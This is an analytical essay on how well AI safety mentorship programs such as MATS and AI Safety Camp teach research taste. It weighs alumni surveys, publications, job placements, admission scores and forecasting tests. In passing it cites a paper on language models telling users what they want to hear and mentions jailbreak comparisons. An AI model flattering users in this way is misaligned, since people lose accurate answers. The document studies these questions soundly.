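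MATS avoids part of the problem by asking scholars about their alternatives at the start of the program, before its results can influence their answers. In the winter program, 24% said that they would otherwise most likely have been doing alignment research without a mentor, and 21% that they would have been working at a technology company outside alignment. These answers were still guesses. One scholar named a job at an AI lab and then admitted that it might not have been realistic. Another would have joined the Astra Fellowship, another program that would have provided a mentor.

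Alumni also can't tell whether they displaced somebody. If an alumnus takes a job that an equally good person would otherwise have filled, her career has changed but the field has gained little. Thomas-Walters pointed out that only the employer knows who the other candidates were.

### Why people misjudge their own taste

Even if alumni knew exactly what would have happened without the program, they would still have trouble judging their own taste. A scholar can't say whether she usually finds fruitful directions without knowing which directions were fruitful, and that takes some of the judgment she is trying to rate. Whether she chose good problems may not be clear until years after the survey. Until then, she is mostly reporting her confidence, which Neel Nanda warns tends to grow before good intuitions do.

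Learning can also lower a rating. In summer 2023, two scholars rated their understanding of the main alignment agendas one point lower at the end of the program than at the start. MATS suggested that they might have rated themselves inconsistently or realized that they had known less than they thought. An alumnus suggested that their understanding might actually have worsened, as MATS had led him to concentrate on a few areas and read less widely. MATS staff agreed that forgetting was plausible, because scholars had given their first rating just after a broad course on alignment.

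The ratings don't show which of these explanations is right, and rising ratings are also hard to interpret. A one-point gain could understate a scholar's improvement if her standards rose during the program, or overstate it if she mainly became more comfortable with the field's vocabulary. In that summer's cohort, scholars said their technical skills had improved, yet more of them saw software engineering experience as an obstacle to their careers at the end than at the beginning, probably because they had learned how much the work demanded.

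The +1.35 could therefore be higher or lower than the actual improvement in scholars' taste, and whether the program caused that improvement is a separate question. Mentors also rated scholars' taste, but in winter 2023-24 they did so only once, halfway through the program, so their ratings can't show a gain.

### What surveys are good for

Alumni are much more reliable about what happened to them than about how the program changed them. In the 2024 survey, 63% said they had met a research collaborator through MATS, and people generally know where they met their collaborators. For a similar reason, Hobbhahn's statement about Apollo Research deserves more weight than a rating of taste. A founder can often point to the meetings and decisions that led to an organization, though he still has to guess whether he would have started a similar one by another route.

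MATS scholars reported a moderate improvement in their research taste after ten weeks with a mentor. One would expect this if MATS teaches taste, but also if ten weeks of any research improves it or if scholars just became more confident. If they had reported no improvement, it would be harder to argue that the program taught taste.

More specific questions would help. Before the program, MATS could ask each fellow which problem she would work on without guidance, and why. Afterward, it could ask which of those reasons she gave up and what changed her mind. A fellow who dropped a project because her mentor showed her that its central experiment couldn't distinguish between two hypotheses would be describing a specific lesson that another researcher could check. MATS could also list taste separately from technical skill, and report "possibly" and "probably" as two figures.

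MATS could also ask near-miss applicants for its two taste ratings, on the same dates as the fellows. If their average also rose by about 1.35, the fellows' gain would no longer appear to come from the program. A smaller rise would be harder to interpret, because admission to MATS might itself lead people to rate their judgment more highly.

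## What careers and publications show

Anyone can look up where alumni work and what they have published, even for alumni who never answered a survey. These records are better than self-reports for learning what happened after a program. They measure research taste only indirectly, because people get jobs and publish papers for many other reasons.

### The assessment of AI Safety Camp

In 2024 the organizers of AI Safety Camp paid Arb Research, a small consultancy, $10,000 for an assessment. In it, Holton and Yagudin tried to estimate how many participants had become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

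Holton and Yagudin traced 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which ran online and were long enough ago for later work to have appeared. Twenty-one had published nothing before the camp but had since published on AI or AI safety, not counting the camp project or anything that grew out of it. For a more conservative figure, Holton and Yagudin removed people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight. They also surveyed participants from every camp. Of the 24 who replied, four called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going.

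| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First published on AI or AI safety after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| The same, without earlier research experience | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same, if the camp converted nobody who didn't reply | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Holton considered 7.9% the most reasonable figure for the share of participants the camp turns into new researchers, and was 70% confident that the share is 5–10%. With about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000.

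For eight people out of 101, sampling error alone gives a 70% range about as wide as Holton's. His estimate therefore makes almost no allowance for the possibility that some of the eight would have become researchers without the camp. Holton and Yagudin acknowledged this possibility, since the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety. Participants without research experience may also be young. A student who attends at 21 and publishes her first paper at 23 could be on the same schedule as classmates who never applied, and the assessment had no comparison group to check this. The estimate could also be too low, because it excludes any help the camp gave to people who had already published.

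Arb declared a conflict of interest because its directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp and had friends in the community. Holton investigated independently, but he invited both directors and the camp's organizers to comment before publication. Leech was also one of the respondents who called the camp pivotal, and the assessment presents him as typical of the researchers it produced. There were only four such answers (or five, according to another passage), so his matters. Still, Holton and Yagudin published the unflattering 1.6%, and Holton wrote that he had expected to find almost no real changes of career.

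The camp's assessors declined to judge the quality of anyone's research, partly because it is often unclear how much a piece of work helps safety rather than making AI more capable. They described a field's productivity as the number of researchers multiplied by their effort, their individual productivity and how well the field matches them to projects. They estimated only the number of researchers because they thought such a short camp probably couldn't change the other three factors for long. Better taste would mostly affect those three factors, so they assumed, without testing it, that the camp had little lasting effect on taste.

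In Thomas-Walters's 2026 audit, AI Safety Camp was still the only program that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full.

### What a publication records

A publication shows that somebody finished the research, but the mentor may have chosen the problem. MATS's web page *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* features a 2023 paper on why language models tell users what they want to hear. The paper has nineteen authors, and MATS lists one of them, Meg Tong, as its fellow. On the same page, alumnus Dan Valentine recalls that his mentor gave great advice on the direction of the research and got the team access to more models and computing power. A paper written with that kind of help reflects the mentor's taste and connections as well as the fellow's work.

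Acceptance at a leading conference shows that expert reviewers approved the work, but the decision depends partly on who those reviewers are. Organizers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, have run two experiments to measure this effect. In 2014 they sent about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, reported that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but they agreed on only 22 of those acceptances.

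*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment with 882 papers at the 2021 conference. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, while random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35%. The committees agreed even less about which papers deserved a talk or other special presentation. One picked 29 and the other picked 25, with only three in common.

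Acceptance still provides some information about an individual paper. In 2021 the second committee accepted about 49% of the papers that the first had accepted, but only 15% of those it had rejected. More recent conferences seem to be about as inconsistent. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public review scores from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, to estimate that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend between 2017 and 2025. The method somewhat understated disagreement when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment.

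Individual reviewers don't agree much either. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, a 2026 paper, reports that across reviews from 46 conferences, independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that even co-authors at NeurIPS 2021 disagreed on the relative merits of their joint papers about a third of the time.

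This noise matters most when someone judges a fellow by a single paper. Across a hundred fellows, much of it would average out. If their acceptance rate were higher than a fair comparison group's, that would suggest reviewers preferred their papers. But reviewers may prefer the wrong papers. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both chose papers by their number of references would agree with each other and still be wrong.

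### Citations

Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether the papers that reviewers liked had more influence. Seven years after the 2014 conference, review scores had almost no correlation with citations among 414 accepted papers (0.05, where 1 is perfect). This may be partly because the committees had already rejected most low-scoring papers, which narrowed the range of scores. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. They advised putting less weight on publications at top conferences when assessing researchers.

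Citation counts also depend heavily on how long papers have been out. When MATS invited applications for summer 2026, it reported more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations. It has since reported more than 220 papers with over 19,000. The number of papers grew by about half, while citations grew to about two and a half times the earlier total. Much of the increase probably came from older papers being cited more as more people found them.

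MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives figures by cohort. In a cohort that had had about two years to publish, 26 of 42 fellows had done so, and the cohort averaged 33 citations per fellow. In one that had had about six months, 12 of 87 had published, and the average was 2.2. Comparing the cohorts without accounting for this difference in time could make the program seem to have become much worse.

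A place in MATS might lead more people to read a fellow's work, much as the Howard Hughes appointment led more people to read scientists' earlier papers. Even a comparison over equal periods would have to account for this credential effect.

### Founders and first projects

About 10% of MATS alumni had co-founded an AI safety start-up by the time the program invited applications for summer 2026. Starting a research organization usually requires a view about which neglected problem deserves several years of work, so it reflects problem judgment more than getting a job does. But founders also need money and colleagues. Marius Hobbhahn credits MATS with making Apollo Research possible because founders need to know and trust each other, and the program let them meet and see each other's research progress before committing. His account is good evidence that MATS helped bring about Apollo, but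 it isn't evidence that a mentor taught him which problems to choose.

Jesse Hoogland's history is more relevant to problem choice. He joined a stream on deceptive AI, and while there he became interested in how AI systems develop as they train, which led to the research agenda at Timaeus. He evidently didn't just adopt his stream's subject. He might have gained that independence from the program or already had it when he applied.

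Thomas Larsen, another alumnus, says that without MATS he would have been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical approach to alignment, because he liked math and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. After the program, he felt able to focus on the most important parts. He went on to found a policy advocacy organization and now researches the future of AI. Anyone can verify that he changed direction, but the explanation is his own, and MATS chose to put it on a page that advertises the program.

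A more systematic measure would be the first project each alumnus chooses after leaving their mentor. Holton and Yagudin did part of this when they excluded camp projects and follow-on work from their counts. An evaluator could also find out who proposed the project, whether the former mentor was still involved, and which alternatives the alumnus turned down and why, since those reasons might be as informative as the choice itself.

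Many alumni won't be able to choose their own projects right away. The MATS extension can last another year, and after that an employer or doctoral supervisor may set the agenda. Five months after the spring 2024 extension, a third of the 18 alumni who replied to MATS were doing independent research. Independent researchers would be the easiest to study, but people who can get funding to work alone may already have better judgment than their peers. Others might not choose a project for years, and by then their jobs would also have shaped their taste. Someone would also have to judge whether alumni chose good problems, and alignment researchers often disagree about that.

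Publications from the program itself are weak evidence that someone can do independent research. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what the field needed. Organizations reported that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

### What a placement records

A job placement shows that an employer wanted to hire a fellow, which is not always evidence of research taste. Employers do want taste, and the MATS interview report describes it as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. But demand at the time was strongest for people who could quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. A fellow can get one of these jobs and do it well without ever choosing a research problem.

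When hiring, the employers relied mainly on having worked with the candidate or on a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. A program can provide that signal whether or not it teaches anything. AI Safety Camp offers a weaker credential than MATS, but 14 of 20 survey respondents had listed it on later applications, and two of them thought it had been crucial to getting grants and jobs in AI safety.

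Job categories can also be hard to interpret. In its 2025 alumni survey, MATS recorded 94% of the 18 respondents from one cohort as working at an AI safety organization and 100% as working at a frontier lab. The categories must overlap almost completely, so neither percentage shows how many of these people do safety research.

People who fund and follow these programs disagree about whether jobs are the right measure. Hazell (2025) argued in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* that such programs often give donors excellent value. In the comments, someone who had recommended donations to Horizon, a policy fellowship, said the best measure was where participants ended up, combined with a subjective assessment of how good they were, but admitted there was little data to share on that assessment. Michael Dickens replied that he didn't doubt the fellows' talent but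 worried they might not use their positions to reduce risk. He thought their public work was better evidence of whether they would. For judging taste, Dickens's point is stronger, because a job title doesn't show what a person chooses to work on when given the freedom.

### Acceleration and screening

Commenting on Holton and Yagudin's assessment in 2024, Ryan Kidd said that MATS helps more by accelerating researchers than by converting people to the field, so counting conversions would miss most of the benefit. He thought that without MATS, a junior researcher would realistically apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

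Suppose MATS helps someone become a researcher in 2026 who would otherwise have become one in 2028. The program has added two years of work, but a conversion count would record either a whole career or nothing. Those two years could be very valuable if the field is short of time. Another discussion under the Arb assessment used a discount rate from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, under which each year's work is worth 20% less than the previous year's. At that rate, starting three years sooner roughly doubles the value of a career.

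ARENA, a five-week program in London that teaches machine learning skills for AI safety, lists faster career transitions among its four success criteria. An evaluator could measure this acceleration by comparing when fellows and narrowly rejected applicants got their first research jobs, since those dates are often public. Starting a research job a year early could also affect someone's taste by giving her an extra year of experience, though that advantage may shrink over time.

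A program can also help employers by finding good people, even if it teaches them nothing. An organization that hires a MATS fellow benefits from the program's screening of a large applicant pool and from the judgment of a mentor who has watched the fellow work for twelve weeks. Some of the organizations that MATS interviewed wanted four-week trials purely to assess candidates. They thought this would let them screen four to five times as many people, though less research would get done. If screening were the only benefit of a mentored program, a four-week trial would probably be a better use of resources.

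Employers could estimate the value of a program's screening by asking what they would have spent to find the same person themselves, but they would also have to consider whom the program missed. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, often after reviewers spend very little time on each application. If employers rely on those decisions, a strong researcher who was unlucky with one application may also find it harder to get a job.

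### When a placement adds to the field

Thomas-Walters argues that a placement adds a researcher to the field only if the alumnus would not otherwise have got there and the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. If the employer would have hired someone equally good, the alumnus has displaced that person.

Suppose 75 of a program's 100 alumni work in AI safety. If 50 of them would have done so anyway, and 20 of the other 25 took jobs that equally good candidates would have filled, the program has directly added five researchers. It may have added more if the displaced candidates found useful work elsewhere in the field. Similarly, a program that gets one person into a job sooner may keep another waiting.

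How often displacement happens depends on whom employers struggle to find. Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and concluded that the field had plenty of junior researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them. The organizations that MATS interviewed reported the same shortage. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors, so organizations with money to hire still turn promising people away. Hazell wrote in 2025 that employers were competing for a small pool of qualified people, but he meant people who could contribute almost immediately.

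This evidence is less independent than it looks. Żurek, who had been in the field for four months, warned that the review relied heavily on material from Kidd and MATS, and the MATS interviews collected impressions without counts. Data on how long vacancies stay open and how many suitable people apply would be a better test.

If the shortage is real, displacement is probably common in junior jobs, because junior hires use up limited supervision time. An alumnus who can choose good problems and supervise others adds to that time. Kidd similarly argues that the number of research leads who can define and run useful projects limits how many people the field can absorb. He adds that several MATS mentors credit the program with helping them become research leads, so MATS may be teaching some of its mentors too.

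Nina Panickssery took part in MATS in summer 2023, joined Anthropic, and has since mentored several cohorts at MATS and at SPAR, another research mentorship program. She counts once in a placement rate, the same as an alumnus who took a job that the next candidate would have done equally well.

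## What admission scores predict

A program can select for research taste only if its admissions process reveals who has it. The most detailed evidence is in *MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned collection of 31 short analyses dated 10 May 2026 and prepared to help redesign admissions for the autumn cohort. MATS staff probably made it, because the analysis *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compares the new process with "what we had before" and credits part of the work to someone who shares a first name with the staff member who runs applications at MATS. AI probably helped, because the notes to *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* mention a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. The commentary sometimes contradicts the tables beside it, and the tables are more reliable.

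For summer 2026, a language model scored applicants to the experimental track on three criteria, which were research skills (50% of the total), technical execution (35%) and soft skills (15%). MATS used the total score to decide which of them reached the mentors. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 804 of 2,203 applicants across all tracks reached that stage, while the overview gives about 600. Each stream then ranked only the people it wanted, and 189 applicants made at least one stream's list.

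### The research-taste test

Many of the experimental streams also had their applicants take a work test of research taste. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the scores of 393 takers with the mentors' decisions, using the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect predictor gives 1.

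The taste test had an AUC of 0.634, and the composite score, which covers much more of the application, had 0.624 among the same people. Both are only slightly better than guessing, and the difference between them could easily be chance. Streams ranked 47% of the people with the test's top grade and 12% of those with its bottom grade.

MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports that the people whom mentors ranked averaged 54.2 points on the test, while the other test takers averaged 50.4. Judging from the spread of the scores, that gap is about half a standard deviation. If the test measures taste, the people mentors ranked had more of it, on average, before MATS trained them.

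Mentors' rankings may not measure research taste, because they are themselves judgments about who looks promising. The test might predict rankings because it measures taste, or because it rewards something else that mentors like, such as clear writing. The mentors may also have relied on the test when ranking. Streams chose whether to use it, so their mentors probably saw the results. If those mentors trusted the test, their rankings would follow the scores, and the test would look predictive even if it measured nothing.

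The test takers also weren't representative of all applicants. They had higher composite scores than applicants who didn't take the test, and streams ranked 26% of them, compared with 11% of the others. The sample also includes 24 people whom MATS had flagged for misusing AI on the test. They averaged 64 points, about the same as the top grade among the other takers, but streams ranked only three of them. Excluding them would probably raise the test's AUC to about 0.66.

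The strangest result is the near-zero correlation (0.03) between taste test scores and the composite score. Half of the composite is supposed to reflect research skills, so if taste grows with research experience, as Neel Nanda believes, the two scores should rise together at least a little. The test's two parts correlate at 0.64, so it isn't pure noise. If the parts were independent measurements of the same thing, the whole test would have a reliability of about 0.78, where 1 means no random error. Most takers had already passed a cutoff on the composite, which would weaken the correlation, but the effect would have to be large to bring it down to 0.03. Either the test measures something other than taste, or the composite is a poor measure of research experience, or experience improves taste less than Nanda thinks.

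The low correlation also affects how much of a head start selection could give fellows. In the earlier example of a program that teaches nothing, admitted applicants were 1.38 standard deviations ahead of rejected ones in taste. If the composite is unrelated to taste in the whole applicant pool, MATS's first cutoff doesn't select for taste, and only the mentors' choices do. The head start might then be closer to the half standard deviation seen on the test.

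Because the test and the composite are nearly unrelated, using both should predict better than using either alone. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that adding the test to the composite raised the AUC from 0.624 to 0.669, though the confidence interval for the improvement just includes zero. No other signal MATS tried added more.

MATS also scored how applicants prioritized different risks from AI, which is closer to problem judgment. In MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, that score had an AUC of 0.646 among all applicants and 0.612 among those on the experimental track who reached the mentors. But people disagree about which risks matter most, so a program that rewards certain priorities may just select applicants who already agree with it.

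### What mentors look for

Among experimental-track applicants who reached the mentors, the composite score predicted mentors' choices with an AUC of 0.68. The AUC was 0.82 among everyone who applied to the track, but much of that figure reflects MATS applying its own cutoff, since applicants below it mostly never reached a mentor.

The composite only weakly predicts how a stream orders the people on its list. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* covers 25 streams that ranked at least five people. The correlation between the composite and the stream's order averaged about 0.15 and ranged from −0.60 to +0.88. Most streams ranked ten people or fewer, and with lists that short, chance alone would produce about as much variation between streams. Mentors may well have different ideas of a good researcher, but these correlations don't show that they do.

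### Predicting how fellows perform

A mentor who ranks an applicant is only predicting how they will do. Mentors' ratings of fellows they have worked with are a better check. MATS had these ratings for several earlier cohorts, but not yet for summer 2026, so it couldn't compare them with results from the taste test.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests how well fellows' coding scores, education and experience predict their mentors' ratings of them. For two of the three cohorts, it also includes reviewers' scores of their applications. According to the commentary, these features account for less than 25% of the variation in ratings (R²) in every cohort, but the table lists 34% for one cohort and 26% for another.

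Even the figures in the table are probably too high, because a model with several predictors and only 55 to 67 fellows per cohort will fit some of the noise. The list of predictors suggests that the first cohort had five and the others had nine. If so, random numbers would have achieved an R² of about 0.09, 0.14 and 0.17 in the three cohorts. The second row below applies the standard correction for this.

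| | MATS 7.0 | MATS 8.0 | MATS 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² for mentors' ratings | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| R² corrected for the number of predictors | −0.01 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Coding score: AUC for admission | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Coding score: correlation with ratings | −0.11 | −0.18 | 0.02 |

The most useful predictors seem to be reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. MATS found that these four scores alone had an R² of 0.16 in one cohort and 0.18 in the next, or about 0.12 in both after the same correction. A language model's count of each applicant's skills, a simplified version of the summer 2026 process, predicted almost nothing.

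Coding scores predicted which applicants got in but not how highly mentors rated them. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* calls this the "CodeSignal paradox", after the company that made the test, and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That recommendation goes too far, because MATS used the scores when it chose fellows, which could produce the same kind of trade-off as in Small's simulation of physics admissions. The ratings fit this explanation. In all three cohorts, better coders got lower marks for "mission alignment" (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), as one would expect if MATS made exceptions for weaker coders who cared a great deal about safety. Coding skill might still predict performance among all applicants. MATS has kept a coding assessment of three to five hours for winter 2027.

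Application data did somewhat better at predicting publications, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78. MATS warns that these figures are probably too high, because it tested the predictions on the same small groups it had used to make them. In the two latest cohorts, the strongest predictor was the reviewers' score for what the applicant had already published. So at least part of the alumni publication record comes from people who were already publishing when they applied.

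### What mentors' ratings measure

Mentors rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and mission alignment. Research taste isn't one of the four. A mentor might take it into account under research execution, but a fellow who efficiently finishes a pointless project could also score well on it.

MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that the four ratings are also correlated, typically at about 0.5 to 0.6 for two ratings of the same fellow. A single factor accounts for 60–69% of their variation, depending on the cohort, compared with about 25% if the ratings were unrelated. The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a fellow influences every rating. That is plausible, but some fellows may really be better at everything, and these figures can't distinguish the two explanations. In either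 case, the ratings mostly reflect whether a mentor was pleased with a fellow, and we can't separate out the mentor's opinion of the fellow's taste.

Fellows' research plans might be better evidence of taste, because fellows have to explain in them what is worth doing. Reviewers score these plans, but MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that the scores hardly correlate with mentors' ratings (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in successive cohorts) or with later publications. It concludes that mentors' ratings are the cleaner measure, and mentors did see much more of the fellows' work. But if the aim is to measure taste, the low correlations could equally mean that the reviewers noticed something the mentors didn't rate. Both measures could also be too noisy to be useful.

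Fellows' average ratings stayed fairly flat over four cohorts, at 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of 10, according to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*. It describes them as remarkably stable and reports no visible improvement when MATS introduced some central review of applications in the fourth cohort. Yet 40% of fellows in that cohort averaged 8 or more, compared with 22–33% in the earlier ones. There may have been a small improvement, though mentors also change between cohorts.

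Mentors' ratings could stay flat even if fellows improved, because the mentors' standards could rise too. A mentor who has supervised three excellent fellows will probably expect more from the fourth.

### Why weak prediction isn't evidence of teaching

Even if applications barely predict which fellows do well, the program may not be making the difference, because a program that taught nothing could produce equally weak predictions. The analysis leans toward crediting the program when it attributes much of fellows' performance to things that happen after they apply, such as the project and how well they suit their mentor. These factors probably do matter.

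In the earlier example of such a program, the admission score accounted for only about a seventh of the variation in fellows' taste because of range restriction. If mentors rated the fellows and half of the variation in those ratings were noise, the score would account for about 7% of the variation in ratings. The reviewers' scores at MATS accounted for about 12%, so MATS's predictions are no worse than one might expect without any teaching.

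Teaching taste doesn't necessarily make admission scores less predictive. If a program raised every fellow's taste by the same amount, the best fellows at the start would still be the best at the end, and the scores would predict their performance just as well. Predictions get worse only if some fellows gain much more than others, which could happen because some mentors teach better or because some projects work and others don't.

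For the same reasons, weak prediction isn't good evidence that MATS selects badly. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compared the composite with a five-hour engineering test that a joint Anthropic and OpenAI stream gave its applicants. The correlation was only 0.05, but all 87 people who completed the test had already passed several rounds of selection. With so few people, the true correlation within that group could be anywhere from about −0.17 to 0.26. The test also measured engineering, so even a strong correlation would have been little evidence that the composite predicts taste.

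The summer 2026 ratings will let MATS compare scores on the taste test with performance for the first time. A correlation near zero would be hard to interpret, since mentors have already removed many low scorers. A clear positive correlation would suggest that the test can identify people who go on to impress their mentors, but it wouldn't show how much those mentors had taught them. Measuring that would require giving the test again.

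### Judging people early

Experienced researchers also find it hard to tell which newcomers will become good. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, Chan (2023) argued that taste is especially hard to assess because almost everyone starts out with poorly thought-out ideas and improves with practice. If he is right, even a careful reader may learn little from an application about the applicant's eventual taste.

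An anonymous senior safety researcher sent Chan some rough data on 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already wanted to work on AI safety. The researcher guessed how promising each person had seemed at the time, out of 10, and rated how promising each seemed now. The average change was 0.05, so the researcher hadn't been too optimistic or too pessimistic overall. But the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, which is large when most of the ratings were between 5 and 8. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1 to 1.5, the correlation between early and later ratings would be between 0.06 and 0.58.

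The two people who now seemed most promising had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". That matters for a program like MATS, whose staff expect a few exceptional people to produce most of its impact. If mentors can't recognize those people in advance, they can't deliberately select them, although they may still admit some by accepting many applicants.

The researcher advised against taking these numbers too seriously, because they had reconstructed the early ratings from memory after learning how some careers had turned out. Hindsight would probably make the ratings look more accurate than they were. The ratings also relied on meetings, which reveal much less than a full application and a work test. And some of the 60 may have improved because of good teaching, in which case their early ratings could have been accurate at the time.

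Longer trials help but don't remove the uncertainty. Beth Barnes, who was then running a project on AI evaluations, told Chan that she felt very uncertain about most hiring decisions, even after extended work trials. She mainly wanted to know how fast people would grow, which was harder to assess than their current skills. She also noticed that people's performance seemed to depend on how much energy and attention she put into managing them. This is weak evidence that mentoring affects how well people work, though the improvement might not last after the mentor leaves.

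The five-week online phase of one mentor's stream is a long trial of this kind, and MATS (2025) planned for only about 8 of the trainees to continue to the full program. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes 14 of the stream's trainees whose applications had failed the composite cutoff. Streams still ranked eight of them, mostly through this mentor's separate process, but ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had passed the cutoff. The mentor evidently saw something in the trainees that the composite didn't measure. But he had picked them for the training, and they had been learning from it since, so their success isn't a clean test of the composite.

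One way to avoid range restriction is to admit everyone. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* describes a student fellowship on effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible. After two years, the organizers had found no evidence that their interview scores predicted which fellows would stay engaged. Then, for one semester, they admitted everyone they interviewed so that they could later check the scores of people they would normally have rejected. Engagement is very different from research taste, and MATS couldn't find mentors for two thousand people. But a stream with a few spare places could offer some of them to applicants with lower scores.

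### People who apply again

About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied to MATS before. Streams ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. One explanation is that they had become better researchers since their last attempt, without attending the program. If so, fellows might also have improved somewhat without MATS.

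But people also choose whether to reapply. Someone who nearly got in, or who has since published a good paper, is more likely to try again than someone who failed the first screen. Returning applicants are also familiar with the application, and some were unlucky the first time. All of this could make them look stronger than first-timers even if the average rejected applicant hadn't improved.

Returning applicants appear to have had at least as large an advantage over first-timers with the mentors as in the earlier stages. In the table, 278 of the 567 returning applicants on the experimental track (49%) reached the mentors, compared with 513 of the 1,633 first-timers (31%). Of those who got that far, streams ranked 25.9% of the returning applicants and 14.6% of the first-timers. This conflicts with the analysis, which attributes most of the gap to the early stages and reports little difference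 in how streams saw the two groups.

At that stage the two groups had almost the same average composite score (2.51 and 2.44), so the mentors were responding to something else. Returning applicants may have had better judgment, known which streams suited them, or met some of the mentors in the meantime.

Old application records could help separate these explanations. MATS could check how many people who narrowly missed a place applied again, and whether their scores improved. The summer 2026 form asked only whether someone had applied before, not when they had applied or how close they had come to getting a place.

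## Tests that score research judgment directly

Careers, publications and mentors' ratings reflect research taste, but also other things such as coding skill, contacts and luck. It is more direct to give people research decisions and score their answers. A credential might get an alumna a better job, but it wouldn't improve her score on the test. MATS already gives many applicants a test like this. The difficulty is deciding which answers are right, and researchers have done this in very different ways.

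### Predicting which idea will work

One way to test research judgment is to ask for predictions about experiments whose results are already known. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) did this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They showed people summaries of two ideas for reaching the same goal, such as two ways of jailbreaking a language model (getting it to ignore its safety training), and asked which would do better. Both ideas came from the same published paper, which had compared them on at least three benchmarks (standardized tests with numerical scores). The right answer was the idea that won on more benchmarks.

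Wen and colleagues recruited 25 specialists in language models, five for each of five topics, including alignment. About two thirds had published on their topic. They spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, and the majority vote of the five was the panel's answer. The competing model was a version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 older pairs with known results. It could also look up earlier papers.

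| | Right answers on 45 pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five specialists | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best specialist on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned model | 29 | 64.4% |

The panel did no better than chance. The 60% is no evidence that even the best specialists had any skill at this, because Wen and colleagues picked the best specialist on each topic after seeing how everyone had scored on these same pairs. If five people had each tossed coins for nine pairs, the highest score would have been about 69% on average.

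Forty-five pairs are too few to establish much more. The panel's true accuracy on questions like these could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, so such a panel is very unlikely to be right 75% of the time but could be right 60% of the time. The model's lead of seven pairs could also be due to chance. The results are even weaker evidence about individuals, who judged only 6 to 12 pairs each. Someone guessing on nine pairs has a 9% chance of getting at least seven right, so about two in 25 guessers would appear to have good judgment.

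The model's results on a larger set of 1,585 pairs are more informative. It was right 77% of the time, compared with about 51% before it was trained on thousands of results, so the outcomes had a pattern it could learn. Newer models can do something similar without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) found that five current models were right 69–82% of the time when predicting whether a change to a machine learning program would raise or lower its score. Half of those changes were meant to make the program worse, which may have made the direction easier to guess.

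A person could perhaps learn the same pattern, but a fellow sees far fewer than 6,000 results in twelve weeks. New results also take a lot of work to produce. Wen and colleagues tested their model on 33 further pairs of unpublished ideas, and other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea.

The task is also very different from choosing a problem, because someone else has already chosen the goal, the benchmarks and the two candidate ideas. A fellow deciding whether to spend her next twelve weeks on lie detection has none of these, and alignment rarely has an agreed measure that could later show whether she was right. Someone could be excellent at predicting which jailbreak works better but poor at choosing problems, or the reverse.

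### Experts who share a taste

On average, each specialist gave the same answer as the majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward it. The 75.1% figure implies that any two specialists gave the same answer in roughly 55–63% of cases. Guessing would very rarely produce that much agreement over 45 pairs, so the specialists did have some taste in common.

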